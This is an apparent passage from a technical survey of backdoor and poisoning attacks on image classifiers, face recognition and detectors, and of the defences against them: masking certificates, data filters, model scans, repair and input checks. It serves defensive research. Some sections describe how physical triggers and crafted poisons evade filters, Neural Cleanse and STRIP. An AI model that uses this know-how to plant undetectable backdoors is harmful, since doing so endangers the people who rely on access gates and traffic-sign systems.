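2. The first round therefore contains at least one correct label, because $F(x' \odot m^*) = F(x \odot m^*) = y$. If all the first-round labels agree, they must all be $y$.
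3. Suppose a minority mask $m$ gives a wrong label. Its second round includes $m^*$, and $F(x' \odot m \odot m^*) = F(x \odot m \odot m^*) = y$. The labels disagree, so the program rejects the wrong one.
4. Suppose the majority label is wrong. Then $m^*$ is a minority mask, and all of its two-mask images are free of the trigger and receive the label $y$. The program returns $y$ before it gets to the majority label.
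5. If the majority label is right, line 3 removes every wrong minority label, and the program returns the majority label $y$.

The proof doesn't use the model's weights, loss or training data. It depends only on the labels the model gives to clean images with masks on them, so it also holds for a backdoored model, as long as the trigger fits inside a mask. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class, but has to run the check on the suspect model itself, using clean photographs with reliable labels.

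An attacker who controls the training could teach the model to misclassify masked images, which would make the proof useless. This would also lower certified accuracy, which the owner would notice. But if the attacker did this only for images of one person, overall certified accuracy would change little, so it needs to be checked for each class.

No published work appears to have tested PatchCleanser on a backdoored model. Its proof still applies to any certified image, but it is unknown how many images can be certified after the model is poisoned.

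### Triggers that do not fit

If the trigger is larger than the mask, line 1 of the proof fails. Every first-round image still contains part of the trigger, so all the labels can be wrong in the same way, and the program then immediately returns the attacker's label. Larger masks help only up to a point. On ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide, Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of images against a patch 64 pixels wide, but only 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture. The certified share would probably be lower for faces, because a mask large enough to cover a bandana also hides the eyes when it moves up. Some pair of masks therefore hides nearly the whole face, and the model cannot classify the face correctly under every pair. A large print on a shirt causes the same problem.

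Defending against several triggers takes several masks. To withstand two patches, the defence must try every pair of masks in its first round, and certification requires checking every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, this raises the number of predictions needed for certification from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, and 63.2% against a single patch that covered 2%.

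Yuan, Kong and colleagues use a fixed patch to give an unmodified model a backdoor. The attack is unusual because it needs both the patch and a trigger object. Hiding only the object may be enough to stop it, since the patch is designed to leave the model's predictions unchanged when the object is absent. The proof covers this only if the owner certifies photographs taken with the patch already on the wall, not ones from before the attacker arrived.

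Other triggers have no clear edge. A rotated sign, as in *BATT*, changes the whole picture, and a faint overlay can do the same. Even a sticker affects pixels outside its outline, because it casts a shadow and because resizing and JPEG compression spread its colours into neighbouring pixels. Masks for physical triggers therefore need a margin.

### When the model misreads the masked image

The proof also fails if the model misclassifies a clean image with masks on it. In the six-by-six example, suppose the model classifies the clean sign as "yield" when the centre and middle-right masks together hide the word "STOP". The second round for the middle-right mask would then contain one "yield", so the program would reject the only correct label and return "speed limit".

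*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to real German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images on a small network and 4.8% on a ResNet-50. On the small network, a single mask over the centre of the sign caused errors on 50–59% of images, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once their digits are hidden. None of the 651 speed-limit images was certified.

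They then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. On the ResNet-50, clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The training also improved accuracy against actual patches, which were digital and aimed at the undefended model. PatchCleanser with ordinary training scored 74.6%, slightly worse than the 76.6% without a defence, while the network trained on masked images scored 85.7%.

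Poisoned data may undermine training on masked images. If a mask happens to cover the trigger in a dirty-label poison, the network trains on an ordinary masked stop sign labelled as a speed limit, and so learns errors on the kind of images that the proof depends on. With few poisons the effect should be small, and the certification check would reveal it, but Saxena and colleagues trained only on clean data, so they did not test this.

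### Newer certificates

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to pictures with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large improvement, with 75.5% of ImageNet pictures certified against a 2% patch. It uses a single round of masking, with six different masks covering each possible patch position. If the labels predicted for the masked pictures disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

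This rule does not seem to guarantee the right answer. Suppose the six masks that hide a trigger give "stop", a seventh hides half of it and also gives "stop", and all the others give "speed limit". "Stop" appears seven times, so the program returns the majority label, "speed limit", which is wrong. An attacker could also try to make a second wrong label appear exactly six times. The paper's four theorems prove how many masks it takes to cover a patch, but they don't prove that the vote is correct. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older defence that also masks once but only raises an alarm. An owner should not treat the higher figure as a guarantee until someone has resolved this problem.

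Certified accuracy also does not guarantee anything about a particular image received in deployment. It is measured on clean, labelled test images, while a deployed system receives unlabelled images, some of which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking check can never certify an image on which a patch has changed the model's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the predictions disagree and the check fails.

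Their own method uses up to four masks at a time and can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. On ImageNet, it certified 35.1% of such pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, while *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster relative of PatchCleanser, certified none. The patch is small, covering about 0.5% of a picture 224 pixels wide, but an access gate could use certificates of this kind to accept some faces automatically and send the others to a guard.

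## Defences that screen data, models and inputs for backdoors

Masking defences hide the trigger in an image but leave the backdoor in the model. A defender who has the training data or the weights can try to find or remove the backdoor. The defender can filter the data, change how the model trains, scan the finished model, repair it, or check each incoming image. Researchers developed most of these methods against digital triggers, and each method relies on some property that a physical trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, may not have.

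### Filtering the training data

Most filters first train a model on the suspect data, then compare the features it computes for images with the same label. The model assigns that label to a mislabelled poison because of the trigger and to a genuine image because of its content, so their features should differ. Activation Clustering splits the features of each class into two groups. If the split is clear, the defender deletes the images in the smaller group and retrains the model.

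Spectral Signatures scores every image instead. For a class with features $f(x_i)$ and average $\mu$, it finds the direction $v$ in which the features vary most and computes

$$s_i = \langle f(x_i) - \mu,\, v \rangle^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) removes the top 15% of each class. SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement, uses statistics that a few outliers can't distort much to estimate how clean images vary, then rescales the features so that poisoned images stand out more.

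All three methods work only if the poisons are a minority of their class. Suppose the features differ in only one direction, with genuine images at 0 and poisons at 1, and a share $q$ of the class is poisoned. The average is then $q$, so a poison scores $(1-q)^2$ and a genuine image scores $q^2$. At $q = 0.1$, poisons score 0.81 and genuine images 0.01, so the filter removes the poisons first. At $q = 0.77$, the scores are 0.05 and 0.59, and it removes the genuine images first.

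The second case matches the tests by Wenger and colleagues, who added about 143 poisons to a target class with about 43 genuine photographs. They ran both filters on models with worn triggers, along with Neural Cleanse, which scans finished models, and STRIP, which checks inputs. These are the detection rates, in per cent:

| Trigger | Poisons found by Spectral Signatures | Poisons found by Activation Clustering | Models flagged by Neural Cleanse | Triggered inputs caught by STRIP |
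|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44 | 43 | 60 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 41 | 47 | 10 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 43 | 54 | 0 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44 | 48 | 0 | 21 |
| White tape | 41 | 41 | 30 | 39 |
| Bandana | 45 | 42 | 0 | 39 |

Activation Clustering also flagged 58–74% of the clean images, a larger share than of the poisons, so deleting images at random would have worked better. The rates for Spectral Signatures hardly differ between a thin tattoo and a bandana, which suggests it removed a roughly fixed share of images whatever the trigger.

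When the researchers deleted the photographs that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model, attack success fell by less than 2%. This is unsurprising because about 80 poisons remained. They would make up 16% of the training set, or more if the filter had also deleted clean photographs, and Wenger and colleagues had already found that 15–25% was enough for the attack.

They blame the triggers. In their models, the neuron activations for clean and triggered photographs had correlations of 0.33 to 0.86, perhaps because the network already has features for ordinary objects such as sunglasses but not for a random square of pixels. This explanation is plausible, but the tests can't separate it from the effect of the very high poison rate. Repeating them with 10% of the target class poisoned would show which matters more.

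### Filters against correctly labelled poisons

Spectral Signatures did far better against the clean-label attack by Dao and colleagues. In the 2024 version of their study, the defence removed 97.3% of the poisons and stopped the attack, but it also removed 19.8% of the clean images. Two other filters removed most of the poisons but did not stop the attack.

The share of poisons probably explains much of the difference from the results of Wenger and colleagues. In the later version of the clean-label study, poisons made up 10% of the target class, a proportion at which the filter works well. The crafting process may also make the poisons easier to detect. The attacker pushes them all towards the same trigger photographs, in features or in gradients, so they may share a direction that genuine images of the class lack.

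The number of poisons left after filtering matters more than the share removed. If an attacker inserts 30 poisons, removing 97.3% leaves about one, while removing 80% leaves six. In the tennis-ball tests, about seven poisons still gave a success rate of 16.5%, and the face attacks generally needed fewer poisons than the animal ones. This may be why the other two filters had no useful effect.

The filter's settings alone may explain the loss of clean images. If a filter deletes a fifth of every class and only one class contains poisons, it will delete about a fifth of the clean images whatever the attacker does. In a training set of 10,000 images with 30 poisons, the rates above would mean deleting about 29 poisons and 1,970 clean images. Someone looking through the deleted images would find about one poison in every 70, and its noise would be faint.

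The 2026 version tested 15 defences from four families, and the attack withstood most of them. Dao and colleagues report that Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE found some poisons but often flagged many clean images. The other method with good results was attention distillation, which repairs a finished model.

Defences against Sleeper Agent, the clean-label attack with a hidden digital patch, show a similar trade-off. The attack's usual success rate was 85%. Souri and colleagues reduced it to 37% with Spectral Signatures, and the model's clean accuracy was 89.9%. Activation Clustering reduced the success rate further, to 15%, but clean accuracy fell to 72.4%.

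A filter's settings are also harder to choose in practice than in a test. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) gave the filters the exact number of poisons. With this information, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both stopped a feature-matching attack completely, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, neither helped against a small visible patch on 5% of the whole dataset.

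An attacker who knows the filter can craft poisons with low abnormality scores. Geiping and colleagues point out that any measure of abnormality a defender uses can also become a term in the attacker's loss. When the trigger is a worn object and the poisons are mislabelled photographs, the attacker can't adjust the pixels as finely, but can choose photographs that already score low on a surrogate model.

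Scraped data may also contain poisons from several attackers. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* found that every defence it tested sometimes failed against several attacks at once. Spectral Signatures gave the best overall protection on CIFAR-10 but failed on German traffic signs. A filter based on image frequencies kept attack success low on CIFAR-10 only by removing so much data that the model's accuracy fell to chance.

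### Diluting the poisons during training

A defender can leave the poisons in the data and make it harder for the network to learn from them. In Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, the defence is strong data augmentation. One version, mixup, averages $k$ training images and their labels:

$$\hat x = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i, \qquad \hat y = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i$$

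With $k = 4$, a poisoned image makes up only a quarter of any picture the network sees. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

A backdoor attack that put a random patch of 4 by 4 pixels on 10% of the target class's images in CIFAR-10 succeeded 45.6% of the time without a defence, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering made almost no difference. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 94.3% to 95.1%. When every image in the target class had the patch, CutMix still reduced the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, while mixup had no effect.

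CutMix often covers the patch or cuts a piece of the image that doesn't contain it. The network then trains on target-class pictures without the trigger and has to learn what the class looks like. This depends on the poisons having correct labels. If CutMix covers the sunglasses in a mislabelled photograph, the picture shows someone else but is still labelled as the target. The sunglasses are still the best clue to the label, so the good results may not carry over to the attacks of Wenger and colleagues. A bandana is also much harder to cover than a patch of 16 pixels.

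Borgnia and colleagues also tested augmentation against Witches' Brew, the attack that makes a model misread one chosen image. It succeeds about 90% of the time without a defence. In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew which augmentation the defender used. The success rates were, in per cent:

| Augmentation | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker prepares for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup of two images | 45 | 73 |
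| Blacking out a patch (CutOut) | 60 | 81 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 |
| Mixup of four images | 5 | 55 |
| MaxUp with CutOut | 5 | 20 |

MaxUp, which makes four augmented versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, held up best against the prepared attacker. Mixup of four images lost most of its apparent protection. Each rate comes from about 20 trials, so chance may explain why CutMix did better against the prepared attacker than the unprepared one. Defenders should still plan for a prepared attacker (right-hand column), because augmentation settings are often standard and easy to guess.

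### Training against simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning. For every batch of training images, the software does the following:

1. It assigns about three quarters of the images to a poison group and the rest to a target group.
2. It picks a wrong label for the target group, usually the most common label in the poison group.
3. It runs five steps of gradient matching on the poison group, so that training on those images would teach the model the wrong label for the targets.
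4. It trains the model on both groups with their original labels.

This trains the model to predict the right labels even while its data is being poisoned. The defender doesn't need a clean dataset or need to know which images are poisoned. The simulated attacker also has an advantage over a real one because it uses the model's current weights instead of a surrogate's.

The defence cut the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, even though the attacker had trained the surrogate with the same defence. It cut the success rate of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack from 55.6% to 3.3%. In a test where the victim retrained only the last layer, it cut another attack's success rate from 100% to 10%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6% and training took 40 minutes instead of 8.

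Some of this protection comes with the pre-trained network. When a victim started from a hardened network but retrained its last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data, the last of these attacks succeeded 20% of the time. A company that adapts the same network for many customers could therefore harden it just once.

These tests used fixed images and pasted patches, never a physical trigger. A natural next test would be the clean-label poisons made for sunglasses and tennis balls, since they also consist of faint changes and often come from gradient matching. The 0% result may not hold for those poisons, because the attacker's photographs of the trigger vary much more than a single target image.

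Training with simulated triggers worked better against visible patches when the simulated triggers were cut from real images. Geiping and colleagues put either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Training with random noise patches reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 30% for the checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% for the logo. Training with patches cut from other training images reduced it to about 26% for both. An everyday object resembles the logo more than the checkerboard, so a defender who expects physical triggers should train with patches cut from real images.

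### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually doesn't receive the training data. Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in the weights by asking how small a change can turn every image into a given class. For each class $y_t$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_x \ell\big(F_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

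The second term keeps the mask small. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller mask than the others, because the trigger offers a shortcut. The software compares the sizes with

$$\text{anomaly score} = \frac{\text{median size} - \|m\|_1}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A score above 2 counts as a backdoor.

Suppose the median mask covers 2,600 pixels and the MAD is 300. A backdoor that needs only a 400-pixel sticker then scores 4.9, and the scan flags it. One that needs 1,900 pixels of sunglasses scores 1.6 and passes. This agrees with the failure on the bandana, which the scan missed in every model, and with its one success in ten on sunglasses. (Each percentage in the table above comes from ten models, one for each target person.)

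The scan also missed every tattoo, so size can't be the whole explanation. It searches for a pattern that stays at the same pixels in every photograph, while a tattoo moves with the face. This mismatch may matter less for bright dots than for a thin drawing. The scan also compares only ten classes, so one or two people who are naturally easy to imitate can make a real backdoor look normal.

Neural Cleanse has a second weakness against clean-label attacks. It looks for a pattern that works on images from every class, but many of these attacks affect only one source class. In the tests by Souri and colleagues, the backdoored class never scored above 2. A defender could search for a trigger between every pair of classes, but a system with 100 people would then need 9,900 searches instead of 100. Several backdoors in one model are also a problem because they lower the median that the scan uses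 as its baseline.

### Searching for things people wear

Neural Cleanse produces a patch of coloured pixels, which may not resemble anything a person could put on. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, added a search through pictures of real accessories. The first stage finds a rough pattern $v$ that moves clean faces to the suspected target:

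$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell(F_\theta(x + v), y_t) + \lambda_1\,TV(v) + \lambda_2\,\|v\|_1\Big]$$

Sharif and colleagues used the total variation term to smooth the pattern on their eyeglass frames. Here it keeps the pattern in solid shapes that are easier to match with an object. The second stage takes sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches from the web, fits each to the rough pattern by position and size, and pastes it onto clean faces. The software then ranks the objects by how often they produce the target label.

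The researchers trained 50 face-recognition networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The search used accessories similar but not identical to the triggers. For 74% of the networks, its top five results included an object of the right type and colour. The rate was 56% for brute force, which tries every object at many positions and sizes. With 101 unrelated objects added to the collection, the rates were 68% for the search and 38% for brute force.

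To decide whether to trust a model, a defender only needs to find an object that activates the backdoor, which is easier than identifying the exact trigger. In 92% of cases, the new method found an object that fooled the network on more than 80% of images. When the trigger was a pair of objects worn together, it did so in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for brute force, but it identified the correct pair only 20% of the time.

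The scan was much worse at telling clean networks from backdoored ones. Tested on ten of each, it detected 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. A single run on ten networks can't give 94%, so the figure is probably an average over several runs. If one in 100 downloaded models had a planted backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would have one. Raj and colleagues regard the false alarms as unintended backdoors. That is reasonable for an access gate, since a hat that fools a clean network is just as useful to an intruder as one that triggers a planted backdoor.

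All the triggers in these tests were digital pictures pasted onto faces, both in training and in the search. This probably makes the method look better than it is, because pasted objects matched real ones unevenly in the tests described earlier. The search can also miss an object that isn't in the collection. A defender should therefore treat its top five results as candidates to check, by buying the objects and photographing people wearing them.

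### Scanning without access to the weights

Some suppliers deliver a model as a service or a sealed program, so the customer can see only its answers. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches such models for triggers using simulated annealing. The defender chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, faint overlays, colour filters or warps. The software starts with a random trigger from that family, changes it slightly and measures whether more images receive the target label. It usually keeps improvements, but early on it sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck.

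Because a small change in the trigger rarely flips any image's label, the method uses a smooth version of the success rate that also rises when the model's output moves closer to the target label. It needs only a few clean images and can search for triggers that affect one source class. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across their tests, which covered digital triggers.

For a worn trigger, the defender would have to add a suitable family of triggers, such as sunglasses of any colour and width that sit on the eyes. The accessories collected by Raj and colleagues would be a good start. The defender would also have to reconsider the success threshold. Popovic and colleagues assume that a trigger works at least 95% of the time, as most digital ones do, but many physical triggers in the earlier sections worked on 60–80% of photographs and would still be useful to an intruder.

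An attacker can try to defeat any such search by training the backdoor to respond to one exact pattern and not to similar ones, so that the search has to match the pattern almost pixel for pixel. This works poorly for physical attacks because a camera never records an object the same way twice. A trigger that tolerates changes in distance and light has many working versions, which gives the search more chances to find one.

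### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the owner trains the model a little longer on trusted clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't directly penalise the model for responding to it. Fine-tuning works only if it happens to disturb the weights that the backdoor uses.

Fine-pruning first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, assuming that the backdoor relies on them. That assumption may fail when the trigger is a worn object. Wenger and colleagues found that clean and triggered faces activate many of the same neurons, so pruning those would damage ordinary recognition. They didn't test this defence because it requires trusted data, which they assumed the defender lacked. Geiping and colleagues add that an attacker can craft poisons whose activations imitate those of clean images.

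Attention distillation uses two copies of the model. The owner fine-tunes one on clean images as a teacher, then fine-tunes the other to give the right labels and to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher does. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\ell(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_l \left\| \frac{A_S^l(x)}{\|A_S^l(x)\|_2} - \frac{A_T^l(x)}{\|A_T^l(x)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

where $A^l(x)$ is a map of how strongly layer $l$ responds at each position, and $S$ and $T$ stand for the student and the teacher. If fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, the student is pushed further in the same direction.

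This is the repair that worked well in the tests by Dao and colleagues. Their attack relied on about 30 faint poisons, so a second round of clean training may have had little to undo. A backdoor trained on 143 mislabelled photographs could be harder to remove. The method also depends on fine-tuning to change the teacher's response to sunglasses, because the student copies the teacher.

An owner who has found a likely trigger can fine-tune the model on correctly labelled photographs of many people wearing it. This targets the backdoor more directly than fine-tuning on clean images, which don't show the trigger. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, training on correctly labelled photographs of similar bandanas reduced accidental activations but didn't eliminate them, so the owner should test the repaired model on new photographs, including some of objects that resemble the trigger.

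### Checking each image as it arrives

STRIP is a test for models already in use. The software blends the incoming picture with a number of random clean pictures and classifies the results. A face mixed with many others should receive varied or uncertain labels, whereas a strong trigger should keep producing the target label. STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the $N$ predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\,\ln p_{n,c}$$

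$H$ is 0 if every blend receives the same label with full confidence, and about 2.3 if the model spreads its confidence evenly over ten people. The software raises an alarm when $H$ is too low.

Wenger and colleagues set STRIP's threshold so that it would flag 5% of clean images. STRIP then caught 41% of faces with sunglasses and 11% of those with an outline tattoo. It works well on digital triggers with sharp patterns and intense colours, which remain visible when STRIP blends the input with another image. A real object fades into the other face, so the model's labels vary as they would for a clean image. An ordinary object can therefore evade STRIP even if the attacker did not plan for it.

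A backdoor that affects only one person has a further advantage against STRIP, because blending also fades that person's features. In tests by Souri and colleagues, Sleeper Agent still had a success rate of 62.7% when STRIP was used.

Training a trigger to survive poor conditions could make it easier for STRIP to detect. If the training photographs include haze, glare and low contrast, the model may learn to respond to half-visible sunglasses, and it would then also respond to them after STRIP blends the input with other images. A tester could check this by running STRIP on backdoors trained with and without such photographs.

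At a 5% false alarm rate, a gate with 1,000 honest visitors a day would stop 50 of them, and STRIP would still miss an intruder in sunglasses 59% of the time. Another input check, shrinking and padding the picture, takes little computation but fails once the attacker trains with the same changes.

### Detectors and robots

Most of these methods assume one label per image, so a defender can't apply them to an object detector without changes. A filter would have to compare the features of individual objects instead of whole images, since a poisoned street scene may contain one altered pedestrian among a dozen normal ones. A scan like Neural Cleanse would also need to include "no object" as a target, because an attack that makes the detector miss people has no target class.

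Label files are worth checking separately. Dunnett and colleagues describe an earlier attack that teaches a detector to ignore objects by giving their boxes zero height and width, which a one-line validity test would find. That test would miss the umbrella attack, which deletes the boxes entirely. To find deleted boxes, the owner can run a detector from a different source over the training images and look for people it detects who have no label. If the owner then sorted these omissions by what else was in the picture, about 1,800 unlabelled people under umbrellas would form an obvious pattern.

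Backdoors are harder to screen for in robots that act on images and instructions, because the output is a movement and several different movements can be correct. The trigger may also be a word or the arm's starting position, which screening the camera image would miss. Limits on where the arm can move and how hard it can grip don't depend on the model, so they hold no matter what activates the backdoor. They won't stop an attack that keeps the arm within its normal range but makes it pick up the wrong thing.

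### Which controls fit which defender

A defender who has the training data should check the labels first. Statistical filters failed on the face data of Wenger and colleagues, but a person looking through the target's folder would have noticed the mislabelled photographs at once. In a large dataset, a face-recognition model from another supplier could compare the photographs within each folder instead. Correctly labelled poisons pass this check. Against those, it is worth running Spectral Signatures, if the defender can afford to lose the clean images it removes, and then training with CutMix or simulated poisons. None of these steps guarantees safety against a new attack. Zeng and colleagues report that their Narcissus attack evaded the latest defences of its time.

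A defender who has only the model can still scan it, but a pass from Neural Cleanse is very weak evidence against triggers that are worn objects or that affect one person. The accessory search suits face recognition better, provided that someone then tests the suggested objects in front of the camera. If the defender also has a few hundred trusted photographs, attention distillation is a reasonable precaution even when the scan finds nothing. It takes some training time and may slightly reduce accuracy, but the defender can measure any loss.

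A customer who can only send images to a model and read its answers has fewer defences. Popovic and colleagues sort more than 20 detection methods by the access they require, and only four, including their own, work before deployment without the training data, reference models or the weights. The customer can run one of these four, test the model on photographs of volunteers wearing common accessories, and use masking on live images if the extra computing time is acceptable. Staff at an access gate can also ask people to take off sunglasses, hats and scarves before being photographed, which removes most of the worn triggers that researchers have tested, but not tattoos.
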